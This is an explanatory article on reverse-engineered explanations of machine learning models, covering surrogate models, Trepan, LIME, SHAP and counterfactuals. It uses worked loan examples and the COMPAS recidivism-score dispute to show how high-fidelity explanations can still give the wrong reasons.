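# Reverse-engineered explanations of machine learning models, and why they can be obscure or misleading

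## What is a reverse-engineered explanation, and what are the alternatives?

A reverse-engineered explanation of a machine learning model is a reason for the model's output that someone infers by feeding the model inputs and studying the outputs. The model is a function that a training procedure fits to past examples. It takes a list of features, which are input variables such as an income, a pixel or a word, and returns an output such as "approve" or "refuse". A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its computation, either because the owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex. Most methods for explaining black boxes work by reverse engineering. The alternatives are to study the model's computation directly, or to build a model that people can understand without reverse engineering.

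Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and two late payments on file. The applicant wants to know why, perhaps to make a stronger application next time or to contest a flawed premise, both reasons that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives.

One way to find out why the model refused the application is to resubmit it with small changes. The model still refuses it without the late payments, or with an income of £33,000, but approves it with debts of £9,000. So the debts seem to have been too high. This is a reverse-engineered explanation, also called a reconstructed explanation.

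Suppose instead that an engineer with access to the model's internals follows the calculation. The engineer finds that an early step divides debt by income, which gives 0.40 for this applicant, and that a later component switches on above 0.35 and pushes the output towards "refuse". The engineer disables that component and runs the application again, and the model approves it. This is a process analysis, an explanation that the investigator draws from the model's internal computation and tests by changing that computation.

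Instead of a black box, the bank could use a transparent model, which is a model designed so that a person can read how it reaches its output. For example, the model could be a single written rule, "refuse if debt exceeds 35% of income", and anyone could check the arithmetic.

All of these answers fit the refusal, but the resubmitted applications did not reveal the ratio. An applicant who relied on those resubmissions would pay down debt without learning that an income of £36,000 would have worked just as well.

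### Querying the black box

The usual account of reverse engineering in this sense comes from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), which divides the field in two. In "design of explanations", researchers use a dataset of past decisions to train a model that people can understand directly. In "reverse engineering", they try to reconstruct an explanation from the decisions that an existing black box produces.

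Guidotti and colleagues write the black box as a function b that turns a record x, a list of feature values, into a predicted label b(x). The investigator picks a set of records, runs each one through b, and notes the resulting label. Guidotti and colleagues call these labeled records an oracle dataset, because the labels are the black box's outputs and may differ from the truth. In the loan case, the label is what the bank's model would decide, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The investigator then trains a second, comprehensible model c on the labeled records to imitate b. This second model, called a surrogate, supplies the explanation, which may be a branch of a decision tree, an if-then rule, or the weights of a linear model.

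A surrogate is useful only if it imitates the black box well. Fidelity measures this, most simply as the share of records on which c(x) equals b(x). It is calculated like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels. The table shows this calculation for the invented loan model and a surrogate that someone might plausibly fit after a few queries.

| Income | Debt | Bank's model: refuse if debt/income is above 0.35 | Surrogate: refuse if debt is above £10,500 |
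|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £12,000 | refuse | refuse |
| £33,000 | £12,000 | refuse | refuse |
| £30,000 | £9,000 | approve | approve |
| £36,000 | £12,000 | approve | refuse |
| £24,000 | £9,000 | refuse | approve |

The surrogate's fidelity is 100% on the top three rows but 60% on all five, so a fidelity score means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

Guidotti and colleagues sort reverse engineering into three problems. Model explanation requires a global surrogate, which imitates the black box on all inputs. Outcome explanation requires only a local one, which accounts for a single decision. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for outcome explanation, and in their general form both work by querying the model. Inspection produces a picture of some aspect of the model, such as a plot of how the output moves as one input changes, without producing a surrogate.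 Designing a transparent model is the fourth problem in their scheme.

They also leave aside two awkward questions for lack of literature: whether the investigator can query the black box at will or only study a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the investigator knows all the features. If the bank quietly looks up the applicant in another database, changing the entries on the form will not reveal it.

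### Pedagogical and decompositional methods

The approach is much older than the survey. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first attempt to extract rules from a neural network to 1988. A neural network is made of layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a value. By 1995 there were enough extraction methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish a taxonomy, which classified them partly by how much they use the network's internal workings.

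A pedagogical method learns rules that link a network's inputs to its outputs and ignores the units in between. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing the idea in 1994, when they treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning task whose target is the function the network computes. Their later program Trepan grew a decision tree this way. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few training records remain. Trepan avoided this problem by using the network to label as many new records as it needed.

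Decompositional methods extract a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules that run from input to output. In a toy loan network, one hidden unit might switch on when debt is high and income is low, another when there are more than three late payments, and the output unit might signal a refusal when either is on. Substituting the first two rules into the last gives a rule for the whole network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that such methods assume the units' values are discrete after training, roughly on or off. Hybrid, or "eclectic", methods examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

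Guidotti and colleagues call this contrast "generalizable" versus "not generalizable". A purely pedagogical method works on any black box because it needs only queries, whereas a method that measures distances between the trees in a forest of decision trees can't be used on a neural network. Their terminology is slightly loose, because they say "reverse engineering" gets its name from only inputs and outputs being visible, but they also apply it to the decompositional methods.

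### The other meaning of "reverse engineering"

In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, the phrase means nearly the opposite. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined the field in 2021 as an attempt to reverse engineer a network's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the field's name to separate this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image model and were then attracting growing scepticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a narrow technical sense of the name that excludes tests using only input-output pairs. They also find people using the name far more loosely, sometimes for any interpretability research.

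*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks this second kind of reverse engineering into steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently. A group of parts that together carry out some behaviour is called a circuit.

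The same term therefore covers both methods that examine a model's internals and methods that don't. From here on, "reverse-engineered" and "reconstructed" both mean inferred from inputs and outputs alone, which is the strict form of the survey's sense. Analyzing a network's internals counts as process analysis.

In practice, each kind of work helps the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading", because studies of behaviour show what needs explaining and can guide the search for a mechanism. That seems right, and the engineer at the bank would do well to start from the resubmitted applications. But the usefulness of behavioural studies in finding an explanation doesn't settle what kind of evidence would confirm it.

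### Which inputs, and by what steps?

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish which inputs a model's output depends on from the steps the model used to compute it.

If two models return the same output for every possible input, their outputs depend on the inputs in exactly the same way, but the steps they use to compute those outputs can differ completely. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do this with simple carries. The network had learned a strategy that uses Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and the researchers understood it only in retrospect. A program that added and carried correctly would give the same answers as a network that always answered correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by querying them.

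An explanation of the steps a model takes has to meet a higher standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, so a statistical correlation is not enough. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls for both the algorithm (the "what") and its location in the network (the "where").

The questions often differ in scope as well. Sharkey and colleagues associate feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" They associate mechanistic work with "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" A refused applicant mostly cares about the first question, while the second is more useful to someone auditing the bank's model before it is used on the next million applicants.

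### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity concerns a model's outputs, while faithfulness is the standard word for whether an explanation describes what the model actually relied on or did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce sentences that sound like good reasons, but nothing guarantees that those sentences describe the model's decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

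An explanation can also help its users while misdescribing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the others, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. They also argue against using human judges to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model.

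Jacovi and Goldberg show that fidelity works as a test of faithfulness only under what they call the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Modular addition is a counterexample, because the add-and-carry program could have perfect fidelity to the network and describe none of its steps. Low fidelity is still informative, since a surrogate whose outputs differ from the model's cannot be a complete account of it.

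Researchers don't always use these terms as defined above. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use "faithfulness" for a specific metric, which removes the features an explanation marks as important one at a time and checks whether performance falls in proportion to their scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which brings the idea close to fidelity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on proxies with different assumptions. These proxies can rank the same explanations differently, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*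 (2026) analyses this disagreement formally. Jacovi and Goldberg's broader sense is the useful one for comparing reconstructed explanations with process analyses, provided we treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as they urge, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out.

### How an explanation can be obscure

Guidotti and colleagues complained at the end of their survey that the field had not agreed on what an explanation is. Partly for that reason, "obscure" can mean several things, which need different remedies.

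The most obvious fault an explanation can have is being false about the model. For example, "The bank refuses anyone with debts above £10,500" is false, even if it fits applicants who earn about £30,000 well.

Other explanations are hard to assess because nobody has said which question they answer. "Debt was the main factor" might mean that a change in debt would have reversed the decision, that debt carried the most weight in the calculation, or that debt distinguished this applicant from the average one. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and a score alone beside the word "debt" does not show which is meant.

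An explanation may also be true and clear but only one of many equally good answers. The refused applicant could have got the loan by cutting debts to £10,500 or by earning £34,300, and nothing in the model makes either one the real reason. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the accepted standards. Looking inside the model does not guarantee a single answer, since two researchers may find different algorithms, or different locations for the same algorithm, that fit equally well.

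An explanation can be accurate but too long to understand, such as a complete list of the calculations in a large neural network. Simpler kinds of model can have the same problem when they are large. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Understanding a model also depends on the reader's knowledge. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, a handbook entry, notes that even a decision tree is interpretable only if it is small and the reader knows how trees work and what the data mean. A loan officer might therefore understand a tree that the applicant could not.

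## How do LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees build an explanation?

Trepan, LIME and SHAP all feed inputs to a model and build an explanation from its outputs. Trepan fits one decision tree to the whole model. LIME fits a short formula to the model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP divides a single output among the features.

### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how Trepan turns a neural network into a decision tree. The program first replaces the true labels on the training records with the network's answers. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf, then repeatedly picks a leaf to split. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

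reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of records that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity to the network on those records. A leaf that receives 10% of records and disagrees with the network on half of them scores 0.05. Trepan would split it before a leaf that receives 40% and disagrees on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04.

In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 records for each split, generating new ones when there were too few training records. It generates a record by drawing a random value for each feature, according to how common the values are in the training data. The record must also meet the conditions on the path to the leaf.

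Trepan looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. This can produce an "m-of-n" test, which a record passes by meeting at least m of n conditions. For example, a test in a loan tree might require at least two of these: debt above £10,000, income below £25,000, and a late payment in the past year. Trepan stops splitting a leaf once it is very likely that the network classifies nearly all records there the same way. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

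Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets, using records that neither the network nor the tree had trained on. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grows a tree directly from the true labels.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
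| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 questions on the protein-coding data against 155 for C4.5. But on the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven, and it matched the true label more often than it matched the network. A surrogate can therefore predict well without copying the model especially closely.

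### LIME

A tree with 15 questions will miss a lot of detail in a complex model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoid this problem by explaining one output at a time. Their method is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and it looks for a simple model that imitates the black box near the case in question. For a case x and a black box f, the explanation is

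ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

G is a family of simple models, such as linear formulas. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that g uses. For linear formulas, the error is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over altered copies of the case. Here z is a copy in the form the model takes as input, and z′ is the same copy in a form that a person can read, usually a list of ones and zeros for what is present and absent. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The kernel width σ controls how fast it shrinks. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

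Suppose a black-box model sorts newsgroup posts by topic. LIME makes thousands of copies of a post, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs them through the model. It then uses Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, to choose a fixed number of words, and fits a weighted linear formula to those words, whose coefficients are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues using 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain an output from a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

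"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows why someone might want such an explanation. One of its models distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, which alone would have made it look trustworthy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

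Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail. If a model classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no set of patches of the image will explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. They instead use principles from game theory to determine the scores. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

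The calculation needs to know what each group of features would earn alone. For a case x and a set of features S, SHAP defines this as

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the expected output when the features in S are fixed at their values in x and the others vary. With nothing fixed, v(∅) is the average output. With everything fixed, v is the output for the case itself. The SHAP score of feature i, with F as the set of all features, is

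φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The formula gives the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive way of scoring features that has three properties. The scores must add up, with the baseline, to the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't establish that SHAP gives the right answer. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, point out that each choice of v produces a different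 set of Shapley values, and argue that the usual choice can mislead even when the values are computed exactly.

The number of feature sets is a practical problem because it doubles with every added feature, so 16 features have 65,536 sets and 30 have more than a billion. Another problem is that most models cannot run with a feature missing. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any black box, fills in missing features with values from other records, known as background data. To estimate v({debt}) for the bank's applicant, it would keep the £12,000 debt, insert the incomes and payment histories of other applicants, and average the outputs. This simplifies the definition above by treating the features as independent.

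To cut down the number of sets, Kernel SHAP can evaluate a sample of them and fit a weighted linear formula to the results. This is the same kind of regression that LIME uses, without the complexity penalty and with different weights. For M features, a set of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few features or nearly all of them count most. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly. For a linear model with independent features no sampling is necessary, since the score of a feature is just its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

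### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about scores than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling them this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have made the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the method finds the smallest change that produces the desired output, which they call the "closest possible world". The size of a change depends on how one compares a pound of income with a year of age, and they leave that measure open. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals in many cases, because the smallest change may involve something the applicant can't alter. A counterfactual of this kind states which facts the output depends on but doesn't try to convey the model's internal logic.

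### An example with two features

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, a could mean "has a steady job" and b could mean "has no late payments". We want to explain the output for an applicant with both, (1,1), and all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

If we count each combination once and fit a linear formula in the style of LIME, we get 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. The table compares this fit with the model and with a second model, 0.75a + 0.75b − 0.5, which only adds up its features.

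| a | b | Model that needs both | Linear fit to it | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The linear fit misses by 0.25 in every row, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The model's outputs average 0.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.75. The fit therefore explains two thirds of the variance, and no sum of separate contributions can express the remaining third.

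For SHAP, the baseline is the average output, v(∅) = 1/4. Fixing a at 1 raises it to 1/2, because b is then 1 half the time, and fixing both raises it to 1. So a adds 1/4 if we fix it first and 1/2 if we fix it second. Its score is the average, 3/8, and by symmetry b also scores 3/8. The baseline and the two scores add up to 1, which is the model's output, as SHAP requires.

The additive model has the same average output as the original model, 1/4, and the same output at (1,1). Each feature's SHAP score is also the same, 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 3/8. In the additive model, a adds 3/8 whether we reveal it first or second, whereas in the original model it added 1/4 or 1/2 depending on the order. SHAP reports only the average over the two orders, so its scores don't show this difference.

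But the models behave differently. If the applicant loses the steady job, the first model's output falls to 0 and the additive model's falls to 0.25. This difference would matter if the output set a credit limit, but not if the bank just approves everyone who scores above 0.5, because the two models then make identical decisions. The scores 3/8 and 3/8 don't show that the features work only together in the first model and separately in the additive one, but one more query, with a changed to 0, would reveal it.

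LIME does slightly better here, because it fits the additive model perfectly and with different coefficients. But a model that really was 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25 would get the same coefficients as the model that needs both features, and only the quality of the fit would distinguish them. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate this quality and show it to the user. A user who sees only the coefficients should ask for it.

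Larger models can contain many such interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, generated 2,000 synthetic models with known formulas so they could calculate the true contributions. SHAP came closest overall, but every method they tried, including LIME, became less accurate as they added features and interactions. Their test is fairly lenient because, when two features interact, it compares the sum of their scores with the interaction's contribution, so the 3/8 and 3/8 above would count as correct.

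### Choices the reader never sees

Readers usually see an explanation as a short ranked list or a bar chart. To produce it, someone else chose how to perturb the inputs, what to count as "near", which background data to substitute for a missing feature, and how many samples to draw, or accepted the software's defaults.

Perturbing inputs can produce cases that would never occur. Trepan and Kernel SHAP can both combine feature values without checking that they belong together, so they may pair an age of 19 with 30 years at the same employer. The model still returns an answer, which influences the explanation. For tables, the documentation of MindSpore, a machine learning toolkit that includes LIME, describes drawing each numerical feature from a bell curve with that feature's mean and spread in the training data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, covers many alternatives,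 including sampling from the case's actual neighbours and using a language model's attention weights to decide which words to vary.

"Near" depends mostly on the kernel width. In the two-feature example I counted all four combinations equally, which amounts to an extremely wide kernel.

With straight-line distance, the fit for the same model and applicant is 0.73a + 0.73b − 0.53 at σ = 1 and 0.98a + 0.98b − 0.96 at σ = 0.5. The narrower kernel gives each feature a weight of almost 1, because removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. A very wide kernel roughly halves that weight, because it counts cases where the other feature is already missing almost equally.

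In Endgame, another package that includes LIME, the documented default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, regardless of how the model behaves. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model is highly non-linear, but adds that a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to specify when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown. With a black box, it usually is unknown. Weighting also can't fully repair a poor sample. According to *GLIME* (2023), LIME's altered images generally lie far from the original, so the formula may describe how the model behaves far from the image being explained.

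The choice of background data can change SHAP scores just as much. Suppose that 90% of the background applicants have a steady job, half have no late payments, and the two are independent. In the model that requires both, the scores for the same applicant change from 3/8 each to 0.075 for the job and 0.475 for the payment record. The job's score falls because almost everyone in the background data has one. Both pairs of scores are calculated correctly, but they compare the applicant with different populations, and a bar chart rarely shows which population was used.

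Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background as part of what SHAP estimates. They tested a common shortcut that replaces the background records with weighted cluster centres. The shortcut made repeated runs agree much more closely, but consistent explanations may be estimates of a different quantity. For a decision tree trained on a large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-background version by more than the study's threshold in 89% of explanations made with cluster centres. With randomly chosen records, the figure was 6%.

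The number of samples matters because both methods usually rely on random draws. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on fixed models with 100 background records, the usual number in SHAP's own tutorials, and at most 1,024 feature sets. In one example from a German credit dataset, two runs on the same model and applicant gave different main reasons for the same refusal. The first run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

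That example is extreme. For a neural network on the German data, the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. But on the larger credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the top feature 42.9% of the time. That dataset has only 10 features, so 1,024 sets cover every combination, and the disagreement probably comes from the choice of background records. Using more records would help, but explaining 9,000 applicants once already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

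*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), however, reports that SHAP scores were almost identical from run to run on two datasets, one about customer churn and one about diabetes. So instability depends on the model, the data and the settings, and the only way to detect it is to run the explanation more than once. Fixing the random seed, which the LIME library's documentation lists as an option, makes a result repeatable but no more representative.

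Carmichael and Scheirer also warn that people can adjust these settings until the explanations "look right". The settings that would make an explanation most faithful depend on the black box, which is what the person is trying to understand.

### How widely people use these methods

SHAP is now the most common of these methods in much of the applied literature. Its software package, *shap*, had 7.5 million downloads in a month in spring 2025, according to ClickHouse's download page, and 12.3 million in 30 days in May 2026, according to AlbumentationsX's page. Automated systems reinstall packages constantly, so these figures are a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

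SHAP was the most common explanation method in three of four reviews of health research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, found 22 studies that used specific explanation methods, of which 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers 36 studies, of which about 21 used SHAP, 12 used Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps on images, and 11 used LIME. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 17 studies that used SHAP and seven that used Grad-CAM. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, however, counted 45 studies with feature importance rankings, nine with SHAP, three with counterfactuals and one with LIME.

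Scientists also use SHAP to look for patterns in nature, which is a more demanding task than describing a model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) identified 56 papers that used explanation methods for scientific discovery, and 39 of them used SHAP. The search terms included "SHAP", which may have raised its share.

Popular explanation methods don't always satisfy their users. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists in language software. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, but only four said their explanation methods met their goals.

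Banks also use tools of this general type. The European Central Bank spoke to 13 banks in its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), and most said they could explain in detail how their AI systems reach decisions, partly by using tools that quantify each input's contribution. The summary does not name the tools, and it records no shared understanding among the banks of what "explainability" means in practice.

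## Can an explanation match a model's outputs and give the wrong reasons?

Yes, this can happen even with a very simple model. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income of at least £30,000 and uses no other information. An investigator has a file of 1,000 past applicants that flags those who live in prosperous postcodes. Most people with higher incomes live in these postcodes, so the flag agrees with the income test for 980 of the applicants.

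| | Prosperous postcode | Other postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 or more (approved) | 590 | 10 |
| Income below £30,000 (refused) | 10 | 390 |

A surrogate with the rule "approve if the postcode is prosperous" has 98% fidelity, but the lender's model never uses the postcode. Someone who believed this surrogate would wrongly accuse the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood. If the lender's model instead used only the postcode, a surrogate based on income would also have 98% fidelity, and someone who believed it would wrongly clear the lender.

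The two rules give different decisions for only 20 of the 1,000 applicants, and a random sample of 50 would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. With the full file and accurate incomes, the investigator could see that the income rule fits every decision. But the postcode rule's fidelity is only two percentage points lower, so small errors in the data can reverse their ranking. If the investigator's records put 30 applicants on the wrong side of £30,000, the income rule's fidelity drops to 97% and the postcode rule looks like the better explanation. If the file has no incomes at all, the postcode rule may be the best explanation available.

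An investigator who can query the model has a much easier job, because they can resubmit an application with a different postcode and see that the decision doesn't change. If we pair the incomes and postcodes in the table at random, the postcode rule agrees with the model only 52% of the time. But these pairings include many people the lender rarely sees. That doesn't matter if the model is a fixed income rule, which applies to unusual applicants in the same way as to any others. A model trained on these 1,000 records, however, would have had only 20 examples in which income and postcode conflict. Its answers in such cases could be partly accidental, and might be weak evidence of how it makes ordinary decisions.

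### The dispute over COMPAS

I made up the lender's model, so we know what it uses. The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a set of scores that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept the formula secret.

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict which defendants received higher scores. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending, after controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. For violent reoffending the figure was 77%. ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the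 effect of race".

ProPublica also found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classed as a higher risk for violent crime. This comparison uses only the scores' results, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how COMPAS calculates them. The 45% and 77% figures come from a regression that is in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, and they isolate race only if that regression accounts correctly for everything else.

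*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS handled age badly. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the COMPAS violence score as a weighted sum. The score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with measures of past violence, work and education, and noncompliance. So at any age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history who has just been arrested for the first time. If the guide's formula is right, a plot of the lowest scores against age should be a straight line.

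The general score fell with age along a curve. Each extra year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.033 from there to age 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score fell even more steeply among the young, by about 0.2 a year up to age 22.

ProPublica's regression instead sorted defendants into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band as the same age. The median black defendant in the data was 27 and the median white defendant was 33. On the reconstructed curve, age alone makes the 27-year-old's general score 0.34 higher. A regression that puts both in the same band cannot attribute this difference to age, so it may attribute it to race.

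Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only about 2–3%. With boosted trees, for example, the error for the general score fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once we account for age and criminal history.

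This seriously weakens ProPublica's claim to have isolated the effect of race, but it doesn't establish that COMPAS is free of racial proxies. Criminal history is correlated with race in these data, so it can stand in for race in a prediction. We are in much the same position as the lender's investigator, because we have two surrogates that predict almost equally well, one with race and one without.

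Rudin and colleagues also lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the scores. One questionnaire item asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. If answers like these mattered a lot and closely tracked race, adding race should have helped the predictions more than it did. This is some indirect evidence against a strong proxy for race, but Rudin and colleagues say they can't verify their hypotheses without the real formula.

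They also tested a model that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS looked larger. So unequal error rates don't show that a model uses race, although they may still be a good reason to object to the model. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, had already concluded that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself.

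The company also replied to Rudin and colleagues. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote it as calling the guide's formula "a clearly informal description" that left out "appropriate variable transformations". They take this to mean that COMPAS may well transform age non-linearly, as they had conjectured. If so, they had correctly inferred part of how a secret model works, and its published description was misleading.

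In other parts of its reply, the company identified problems with Rudin and colleagues' analysis. They had compared models with and without age as an input to check that they had removed its influence. The company pointed out that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, an obvious substitute. It also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from using the wrong input.

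Even the number of inputs to COMPAS was disputed, though anyone with the formula could have counted them. Rudin and colleagues had written that COMPAS used up to 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, written in 2018 about a different study, equivant said that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern defendants' needs and are not used in the risk score. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26.

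### Would a perfect surrogate be the original model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the first author of the COMPAS re-analysis, argued in 2019 that higher fidelity can't fix the problem with surrogate explanations. She reasoned that an explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would be equal to the black box, so nobody would need the original. A less faithful one must be wrong about some cases. The Next Web's *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (2020) quotes Rudin as writing that explanation models often "show trends in how predictions are related to the features" instead of mimicking the original calculations. She recommends using a transparent model for high-stakes decisions.

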